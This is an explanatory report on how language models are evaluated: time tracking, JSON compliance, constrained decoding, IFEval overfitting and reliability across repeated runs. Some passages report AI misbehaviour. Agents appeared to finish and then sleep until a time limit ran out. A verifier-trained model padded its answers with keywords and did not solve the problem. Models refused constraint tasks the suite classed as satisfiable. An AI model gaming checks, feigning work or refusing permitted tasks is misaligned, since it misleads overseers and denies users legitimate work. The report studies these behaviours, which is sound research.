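Frontier models still depend on outside information to track time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as agents at maximum reasoning effort, asking them how long they had spent on 23 tasks they had finished. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. Without it, they could use clues such as timestamps in logs, and Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers also removed those clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6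 for the other two. An agent's record of its work usually contains such clues, so a frontier agent may handle time much better than the same model in a plain chat.

Agents with access to a clock did not always keep to a requested time. In a larger experiment with 222 tasks, researchers prompted the agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. On one hard question with a limit of 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and it answered after 15 minutes. Stopping early can be sensible when the work is done, though, and finishing on time doesn't prove that an agent kept working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

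AgentTime did not test whether these models would notice that an old plan had expired. TicToc and the negotiation tests used older models, and the study of returning users did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In that study, results also differed sharply between two versions of the same model. When both could call a clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated a past event as upcoming in 21 of 25 responses, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in none of its 21.

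## Format compliance: output that a program must read

A person can understand the kettle reply whether it gives the date as "2026-12-11" or "11 December". A program usually can't, because it looks for a particular field and expects a particular notation there. Developers describe these expectations in a schema. For the kettle reply, it could look like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
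   "message": {"type": "string"},
   "date": {"type": "string",
            "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"}},
 "required": ["message", "date"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The pattern means four digits, two digits and two digits with hyphens between them. The last line forbids any other field.

### Three levels of compliance

A reply has to pass three checks before a program can safely use it. Each of these replies fails a different one:

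| Check | A reply that fails it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program parse it? | `Here is the reply: {"message": "It will arrive by 11 December.", "date": "2026-12-11"}` | The words before the brace are not JSON |
| Does it match the schema? | `{"message": "It will arrive by 11 December.", "date": "11 December 2026"}` | The date does not fit the pattern |
| Are the values right? | `{"message": "It will arrive by 7 December.", "date": "2026-12-07"}` | The model counted calendar days |

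Software can check that output parses and matches the schema without any information about the kettle. To check the values, it needs the right answer or the source they came from. Output can also match the schema and still contain an impossible value, since this pattern would accept the date "2026-99-99".

The reply that can't be parsed contains the right date, and a more lenient parser would recover it. It would also recover the rows that relation tables lost because of one extra symbol. Scores for format compliance therefore depend on how strict the parser is.

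### When only the prompt sets the format

The simplest way to get JSON is to put the schema in the prompt and ask only for JSON. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. For each question, the model had to list the people and things involved, then list the relevant facts, then give the answer, each as JSON with its own schema. If a reply failed, the software sent back the error message and asked again, up to three more times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2 percent) failed.

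| Main problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Value did not fit a required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Model returned the schema instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Added prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the list of permitted values | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other invalid JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

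A code fence is a line of three backticks before and after a piece of code. Chat windows use it to display the code neatly, but a strict JSON parser stops at the first backtick. Added prose, the problem in the kettle example, was rare. The checking software found no values of the wrong type, such as text where the schema requires a number, but it would have missed some because by default it converts a value like "42" to a number.

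Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures and failed 66.1 percent of its attempts. Without it, the overall failure rate falls to 9.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 4.9 percent of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5 percent.

Models with similar failure rates can need different repairs. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed between 13.6 and 16.0 percent of the time, but GPT-4o-mini mostly broke patterns, Sonnet exceeded length limits, and GPT-4o returned the schema itself. Some of these failures reflect the schema more than the model. One pattern required every identifier to start with a letter, so a GPT-5.6 model failed when it turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`. Sonnet's texts were often only slightly over the limit, such as 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, all 18 of Sonnet's length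 failures disappeared.

Only 48.0 percent of the fenced replies passed once the code fence was removed. Most of the others also broke a length limit. The fence hid this second error, which made retries less useful. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had a fence, and the error message reported only invalid JSON. Haiku's second attempt was valid in 240 cases, and by the third it had stopped using fences. In the 24 cases where it never succeeded, the first and last attempts broke the same length limit. Verma suggests removing the fence first and then reporting any remaining error, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

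### Schema modes from model providers

Many providers also accept the schema as a separate setting and use it to control the output. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) tested these schema modes on 2,761 requests to extract data from web pages. The requests and their schemas came from real users of a scraping library. GPT-5.6 Terra's output matched the schema in 98.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 98.3 percent. The researchers had turned off the "strict" option, which may explain some of the failures.

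Claude's figure combines results from the schema mode and a plain JSON mode, which does not enforce a schema. The test software repeated a request in the plain mode whenever a provider refused it. This happened in 1,704 of Claude's 2,760 completed calls, mostly because the software sent requests faster than the provider allowed. Claude matched the schema in 99.9 percent of the calls that the schema mode accepted. The overall figure implies a rate of about 97 percent in the repeated calls, so Claude needed little enforcement on these tasks.

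In 245 cases the provider rejected the request because of the schema itself:

- 132 schemas were too large or too complex to process.
- 89 used a rule about additional fields that the provider did not support.
- 14 used other unsupported features.
- 10 were badly formed to begin with.

The provider rejected 4.5 percent of the simplest schemas and 91 percent of the most complex, not counting calls that hit the rate limit. Only three of GPT-5.6's calls were repeated in plain JSON mode, but its compliance fell from 99.6 percent on the simplest schemas to 84.4 percent on the 32 most complex. Claude's output matched all 32 of those schemas, although the schema mode had accepted only three of them. A developer with a very large schema may therefore do better to put it in the prompt and check the output.

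### How constrained decoding works

A provider can reject a schema because its software has to turn the schema into rules it can apply while the model is writing. This is constrained decoding. It blocks, at each step, every token that would break the format:

1. **Schema to grammar.** The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings count as valid output. In the kettle schema, the value of "date" must be a quotation mark, four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits and another quotation mark.
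2. **Grammar to allowed tokens.** The software keeps track of where the text so far stands in the grammar and works out which tokens could come next. After `"date": "2026-`, the token "12" is allowed and "Dec" is not.
3. **Masking.** The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. **Renormalising.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. It then picks a token as usual and returns to step 2.

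If *P*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *Z* is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*)/*Z* if *t* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Masking guarantees that each token fits the grammar, but it can force a poor continuation. Suppose that a parcel has not arrived and a "status" field accepts only "delivered", "missing" or "not applicable". A toy vocabulary has five tokens, and the model has not seen the list of permitted values:

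| First token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.60 | yes | 0.67 |
| missing | 0.30 | yes | 0.33 |
| lost | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| delivered | 0.00 | yes | 0.00 |
| applicable | 0.00 | no | 0 |

The model gives "not" a high probability because it usually continues with "delivered", and the software allows "not" because the permitted value "not applicable" starts the same way. After "not", the model gives "delivered" a probability of 0.95 and "applicable" 0.05. But "not delivered" isn't a permitted value, so the software masks "delivered", which raises the probability of "applicable" to 1. The program then reads "not applicable" in two thirds of cases, although the model would have written it only 3 percent of the time without the mask. It would have written "missing", which is both permitted and correct, ten times as often as "not applicable".

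The software checks only whether the next token is allowed, without accounting for how likely the model is to finish the text well after that. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick call this myopic in *The Format Tax* (2026). A better method would choose among complete valid outputs in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the toy example, it would return "missing" 91 percent of the time. Real outputs have too many possible endings to do this exactly, so researchers use approximations. Listing the permitted values in the prompt should also help, because the model can then give "missing" a higher probability from the start.

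### What masking can't enforce

JSON allows any amount of blank space between its parts, so a grammar that follows the standard lets a model keep adding newlines there. When Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried constrained decoding on Qwen3-32B in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, the model sometimes wrote newlines until it reached the output limit, so they dropped the constraint. A developer can avoid this problem with a grammar that limits blank space.

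JSON Schema can't express some requirements, so a program has to check them after the model has finished. Ruiz and colleagues asked for 11 probabilities that added up to 1. The model wrote valid JSON, but the numbers often had the wrong sum, and only 86.2 percent of its predictions met all the requirements. Verma's checks included similar rules, such as requiring a stated count to equal the number of items in a list.

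Enforcement can also sharply lower accuracy when a model has had little training in the format. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-nano competition mathematics problems with reasoning off, and it got 88.9 percent right in free text. Asking for XML, which marks fields with tags, lowered its score by about 3 percentage points, while enforcing the XML with constrained decoding lowered it by 59. Under enforcement, its replies became much shorter, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7 percent on one of the same XML prompts with enforcement, so the grammar alone can't have been the cause. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on enforced JSON. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without enforcement, models made more structural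 errors in TOON, a compact new format, than in familiar ones.

### Right format, wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models fill in a schema with the right values. Each item has a source text, a question and a schema. In one, the model reads about two film directors and must return their nationalities and say whether these match. The 21 models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of the leading models of late 2026. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting.

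The sources came from Wikipedia texts, images of documents and recorded meetings. The models never saw an image or heard a recording, because Singh and colleagues supplied all of them as written transcripts. The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each source:

| Source | Items | Best model | Output matched schema | Values exactly right | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
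| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Images | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

Most models did well on structure. On the text items, the median model's output matched the schema 97.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's output matched it in almost every case, but only 48.6 percent of its replies fully matched the reference answer. The errors can be hard to spot. In one meeting, a team discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35", which looks sensible and which no schema would reject.

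Exact-match scoring is harsh, however. A model gets no credit for returning "United States" instead of "American", or for listing the right items in a different order. The item about film directors also has a free-text "reasoning" field, in which a good answer could easily differ from the reference. Partial credit for overlapping words nearly doubles the best audio score, so 23.7 percent is not the share of meeting facts that the model understood. A reply that breaks the schema scores zero for all its values, which lowers the audio scores further.

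Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the audio items in which the provider enforced the schema for three models. The share of exactly correct values rose by 3.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 0.7 for GPT-5.4. Such small changes make sense, since a schema can require an age range but can't determine which one the team discussed.

Brach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller manual check. They took 100 GPT-5-nano extractions, all of which matched their schemas, and compared each value with the web page. They changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7 percent). Some changes only replaced a paraphrase with the page's own wording, so not all 272 values were false.

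### Do format demands make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that asking for a format such as JSON makes models reason worse. They compared answers given in free text, in a format requested by the prompt, and in a JSON mode that enforced the format. The five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, were small or are now obsolete. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice.

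Some of the losses had little to do with JSON itself. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply, so it had to answer before working anything out. On the school math problems in GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0 percent when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23.4 percent when it also gave a schema. But 60 percent of Claude's JSON replies on that task had parsing errors, so formatting probably caused much of the drop. Parsing errors can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 74.7 to 49.3 percent, because its replies had almost none.

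A reply came from .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, pointed out that the prompts were not equal. The free-text prompt described the expected answer, while one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and tested Llama 3 8B again:

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
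|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the new scores are weak evidence that constraints improve reasoning. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a 4-point gain is about six answers. The grammar also required exactly four capital letters, which ruled out many wrong answers. A second reply, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), agreed that the original study had major flaws but, as its title indicates, did not dismiss the risk.

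Research from 2025 helped explain when a format should matter. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model can solve fewer kinds of problem if the grammar restricting its output allows only a finite set of answers and leaves no room for reasoning. They also cite Raspanti and colleagues, who found that constrained decoding made models better at translating sentences into logic, where the format is part of the answer.

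#### The prompt or the decoder?

Lee and colleagues then separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. With reasoning off, they tested six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) on questions in mathematics, science and logic. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

| Condition | Right answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | not required |
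| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for it and software enforces it | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the loss came from the request alone, possibly because it changed how much the models wrote. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71 percent of cases, and models lost right answers most often when the length changed a lot in either direction. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that a model skips steps when filling in a field.

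The loss does not always occur. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did 1 to 3 percentage points better on average when the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it. The older GPT-5-nano did 5 points worse. All four are cheaper models, so these results don't cover their companies' strongest models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

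Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further in October 2026 and argued that enforcement can't hurt if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Their proof is short. If the right answer fits the grammar, masking never removes any of its tokens, and its probability becomes

*P*′(answer) = *P*(answer)/(*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. In the parcel example, masking raised the chance of "missing" from 30 to 33 percent.

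But in the same example, a person would have understood 97 percent of the replies without masking, because "not delivered" and "lost" also mean that the parcel didn't arrive. The proof doesn't account for this. Nguyen and colleagues count such answers as wrong if they don't fit the format, while Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from a badly formatted reply before scoring it. This difference probably explains much of why enforcement slightly lowered scores in one study and raised them in the other. The stricter scoring is fairer for a program that can't read "lost".

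Nguyen and colleagues tested their claim with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the last-letter task, six Qwen models gained 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points when they reasoned freely and the software then enforced a grammar on the final answer. The grammar required exactly four letters, as in Kurt's test. Across the experiments, narrowing down the answer itself in this way produced more consistent gains than enforcing the format did.

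#### Reasoning before formatting

Both studies support the same remedy, letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, they turned on a separate reasoning stage. In the other, they asked for a free-text answer and had the same model reformat it in a second call. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. The reasoning stage improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. With the second call, models often did better than they had in free text, which reformatting alone can't explain. The second prompt repeated the question, so the models may have corrected some of their answers.

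A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) presents a method that uses fewer tokens by letting the model write freely until it produces a certain token, when the software starts masking. In later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Having the model reason inside a JSON field gave mixed results. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 77.0 percent on the last-letter task with the JSON field, compared with 89.9 percent when it reasoned freely first and the software enforced only the answer, but Qwen3 8B did better with the JSON field.

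The order of the fields also matters for the kettle reply. Its schema has no field for counting business days, and "message", which has to mention the delivery date, comes before "date". A model that can't reason first would have to give the date without writing out the calculation. If the developer can't turn reasoning on, adding a field for the calculation should help if the model fills it in before writing the message.

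## Overfitting, rewording and repetition: what a high score leaves out

Verifiers can check much more than JSON. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test suite built from constraints that short programs can check. It became a standard test of how well models follow instructions, and by 2025 the best models passed more than 95 percent of its prompts. A model with such a score may still fail when the constraint is new, the user rewords the prompt or the same prompt runs again.

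### IFEval and its ceiling

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, such as keeping to a word limit, using no commas or answering entirely in capital letters. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three of them. Zhou and colleagues attached random constraints to simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked every prompt by hand.

A prompt counts as passed only if the answer meets all its constraints, and the check has a strict and a loose version. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts this sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text can make the answer fail the strict check. The loose check also tests the answer without such marks, without its first line and without its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can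 also pass an answer that is over its word limit, because removing a line makes it shorter.

In 2023, GPT-4 passed 76.9 percent of the prompts under the strict check, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, passed 43.1 percent. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues corrected some flawed prompts and tested 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored highest at 95.9 percent. The second-best model passed only two fewer prompts, for a score of 95.6 percent, so the suite could no longer separate the best models.

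### How a score can rise without a general gain

IFEval's constraint types are public and each comes with a verifier, so a developer can generate thousands of similar training prompts without copying any test items. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that the Nemotron-4 340B technical report describes training data made with IFEval's constraint types.

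Suppose users ask for 500 kinds of constraint and a model meets each kind 80 percent of the time. Training on IFEval's 25 kinds raises the rate for those to 95 percent and leaves the others unchanged. The model's per-constraint pass rate on IFEval rises by 15 percentage points, but its average over all 500 kinds rises by only 0.75 points. The model has overfitted, meaning it has improved on the test far more than on the ability the test is supposed to measure.

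Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test for this. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. The requests come from real, previously unpublished chatbot conversations, and people checked that each request was compatible with its constraints. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 percent.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap between the two scores doesn't prove this, because the team also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Keeping a balance between questions and statements would probably be harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither.

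One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a small model on constraints such as "at most *N* sentences", using values outside IFEval's range, for example limits of 20 to 40 when IFEval used 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than a model trained on IFEval's own values. A model trained on a wider range that included those values did about as well or better. Some of what a model learns is therefore tied to the particular numbers it has seen, even within one type of constraint.

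### Verifiers as rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues also used verifiers to train models. A model writes several answers to a prompt, the verifiers score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The table shows results for a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
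| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality, scored by a model judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The training used IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, called IFTrain, but none of the types in IFBench. The 19-point gain on IFBench therefore did not come from training on the tested types. But the same researchers wrote IFTrain and IFBench, and both cover skills such as counting and copying, so the gain on constraints from ordinary users could be smaller.

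Goldstein and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain raised its IFBench score from 27 to 43 percent but did not help with richer instructions. Its scores fell by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 points on ComplexBench, two suites that also cover instructions a program can't easily check. These drops are small, but a general improvement in following instructions should have raised both scores.

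The drop on AlpacaEval 2 has a similar cause. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The trained model filled its answer with repeated keywords in bold and did not solve the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second model that rated the whole answer, with a bonus for good answers and a deduction for poor ones. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6 but left the IFBench score at only 30, so most of the IFBench gain was lost.

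### Scores in 2026

The best models now do much better on IFBench. On 23 November 2026, the leader on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was Grok 4.3 at its medium setting, with 83.3 percent. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9. The top score had hardly moved since May, when Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | IFBench, May 2026 |
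|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.3–58.6% |

The ranking differs from the one on Artificial Analysis's broader index of general ability, where Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro, just behind GPT-5.5. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that companies put more training into coding and tool use, which help with many other tasks. Some companies may also have trained on constraints like those in IFBench, since its verifiers are public too. The scores alone can't show how much of the rise since 2025 comes from such training.

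The same constraint types can produce very different scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 48.4 percent on the multi-turn tasks of Xu and colleagues, which use 54 of IFBench's 58 types. These tasks have up to three constraints instead of two, and Xu and colleagues evened out the mix of types after a few came to dominate.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on a second part of their suite, which tests instructions such as keeping a certain tone. This fits the idea that following format constraints and keeping a tone are different skills, but the comparison favours Claude because the same model wrote the tasks, had to solve each one before it entered the suite, and served as one of the three judges.

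Slight changes also lower scores on programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results on 89 familiar tasks with results on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Overfitting is a likely explanation, although some of the changes may have made the tasks harder.

### Ten versions of one prompt

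Dong and colleagues tested small changes more systematically with IFEval++. They turned each IFEval prompt into a group of ten, made up of the original and nine variants written by a language model, three of each kind. If the original asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, the variants might look like this:

- **Rewording:** the same request in other words, still with at least 400 words.
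- **Added constraint:** the same request, plus an instruction to put one blank line between paragraphs. The verifiers ignore the addition and check only the original constraint.
- **Changed setting:** a post of "around 450 words". If a constraint has no number or other value to change, as with JSON, the variant has a different task.

A variant can be faulty, for example if the added constraint contradicts the original one. GPT-5-mini therefore checked every variant using the verifier's code, which was included in its prompt. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed variants, it caught all but three. Accidental flaws may be harder to spot. But GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4 percent of the groups, so at most 21.6 percent of the groups can contain an impossible prompt.

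Under this measure, called reliable@10, a model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts. The middle columns of the table apply the same rule to sets of four prompts, each made up of the original and its three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With added constraints | With changed settings | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
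| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Across the 46 models, the score fell by between 18.3 percent (GPT-5) and 61.8 percent (Qwen3-0.6B) of its original value. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on complete groups.

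These drops are partly expected, because any imperfect model passes all ten prompts in a group less often than it passes a single prompt. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt with an independent probability of 95.9 percent, it would have passed every prompt in 0.959¹⁰, or 66 percent, of the groups. It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. The variants may therefore be no harder on average than the originals.

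The inconsistency is still real, because Dong and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely token by default. Repeating a prompt should usually have given the same answer, so most of the differences within a group must come from changes to the prompt. Changes in wording contributed least, and some other changes made the task harder, since "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400". But in a pilot with Qwen3-8B, even loosening a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail.

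Giving a model several attempts helped a great deal when a verifier could pick out a correct answer. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B completed more groups than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did with one. Two models were also asked beforehand how confident they were of following a prompt, and their answers predicted their own failures little better than chance.

Training on further variants of the IFEval prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate for complete groups to more than 45 percent, while training on general instructions slightly lowered it. But Dong and colleagues removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the model was trained on prompts very similar to those in the test. This may be another case where the score rose without a general improvement.

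### The same average, different reliability

A model can also fail when nothing in the prompt changes. Imagine two models that each take a test five times. The first passes the same 90 percent of the items every time and always fails the rest. The second has a 90 percent chance of passing each item, and its runs are independent.

| | Passes 90% of items every time | Passes every item 90% of the time |
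|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Items passed in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Items passed at least once in five runs | 90% | 99.999% |

The 59 percent is 0.9⁵, which applies the product rule to repeated runs instead of several constraints. The first model is better for unattended work, especially if its owner can identify the items it fails and give those to a person. The second is better if a verifier can choose the right answer from several attempts.

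*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced the all-runs rate under the name pass^*k*. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for *k* runs is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible choices of five runs have no failure, so the estimate is 55 percent. Simply raising the observed 90 percent to the fifth power gives 59, but that method is too high on average, because lucky runs raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it.

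Most real models fall between the two imaginary ones. If the chance of success *p* varies from item to item, then, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains,

average of *p*ᵏ ≥ (average of *p*)ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if *p* is the same for every item. The all-runs rate also can't exceed the average score. A model that averages 90 percent could therefore have a five-run rate anywhere from 59 to 90 percent, and only repeated runs can show where it falls in that range.

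Two leading models can differ much more in the share of tasks they complete on every attempt than in their average success rate. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts, 9 percentage points below Claude Opus 5. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on 17.6 percent of the tasks, 30 points below Claude.

### Increasing the disturbance step by step

Golsefid's framework from August 2026 measures how much disturbance a model can take before it fails. It changes school mathematics problems in seven ways, each with five levels. A language model wrote 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. For most kinds of change, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed rather than on the level the generator was aiming for.

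A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80 percent of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. For example, o4-mini solved 98 percent of the unchanged problems, so it collapses when its accuracy falls below about 78 percent. A dash means the model never collapsed.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
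| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Misspellings and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Different formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Extra background | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| No valid answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Rewording did little harm, even to phi4-mini, a small open model. Conflicting instructions were harder for all four models, and gpt-4o-mini's score already collapsed at level 2, where the added text only hints at the wrong arithmetic operation. Only the answer to the original problem is ever scored as correct. That is reasonable when the added text is a misleading hint. But at higher levels the user's message can include an instruction to disregard the question, and a model that follows it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

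In the last row, the levels are five types of question without a valid answer, and a higher number doesn't mean a stronger disturbance. The right response is to point out the problem. A model judge scored how well the models did this:

| Type of question | Score across the four models |
|---|---|
| 1. Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2. The evidence is fabricated | 78–90% |
| 3. Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
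| 4. The question concerns something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| 5. The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

When a question had an impossible premise, such as a shop selling 30 of its 20 kettles, the models typically carried on with the arithmetic and returned a number. The prompt encouraged this by asking for a final numerical answer, but it did so for every type of question, and the same models nearly always identified missing information. A likely reason for the difference is that the arithmetic can still be done with an impossible number but not with a missing one.

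The collapse points make phi4-mini look a little too good. It solved only 72 percent of the unchanged problems, so its threshold was 58 percent, compared with 78 percent for o4-mini. Its weak arithmetic therefore lowered the standard it had to meet for recognising unanswerable questions, although its 47 percent on impossible premises was still the highest score of the four models. One of those models, gpt-4o-mini, was also the judge, and Golsefid did not compare the judge's scores with human judgments.

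## When a failed item is the fault of the test

A judge that nobody has checked against human ratings, like Golsefid's, may mark correct responses as failures. Refusals, faulty test software and misleading category names can also distort a failure rate.

### Refusals scored as violations

In Vasileva's test of stacked constraints, the verifier for a banned letter searches the answer for that letter. GPT-5.2 often replied that it could not meet the request and explained why. If the explanation contained the letter, the verifier recorded a failure. Vasileva sorted all 5,267 recorded failures on this constraint by cause. The table shows six of the 15 models.

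| Model | Recorded failures | Letter used in a real attempt | Refusals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 3 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 397 | 0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 had the third-highest number of recorded failures on the letter ban but the third-lowest number of real attempts that broke it. Neither ranking is a fair measure of its ability, because a model that declines hard requests has fewer chances to break a rule. Across all items that the suite classed as satisfiable, not only letter bans, refusals made up about half of the failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17 percent for GPT-5.5 and less than 1 percent for the Llama models.

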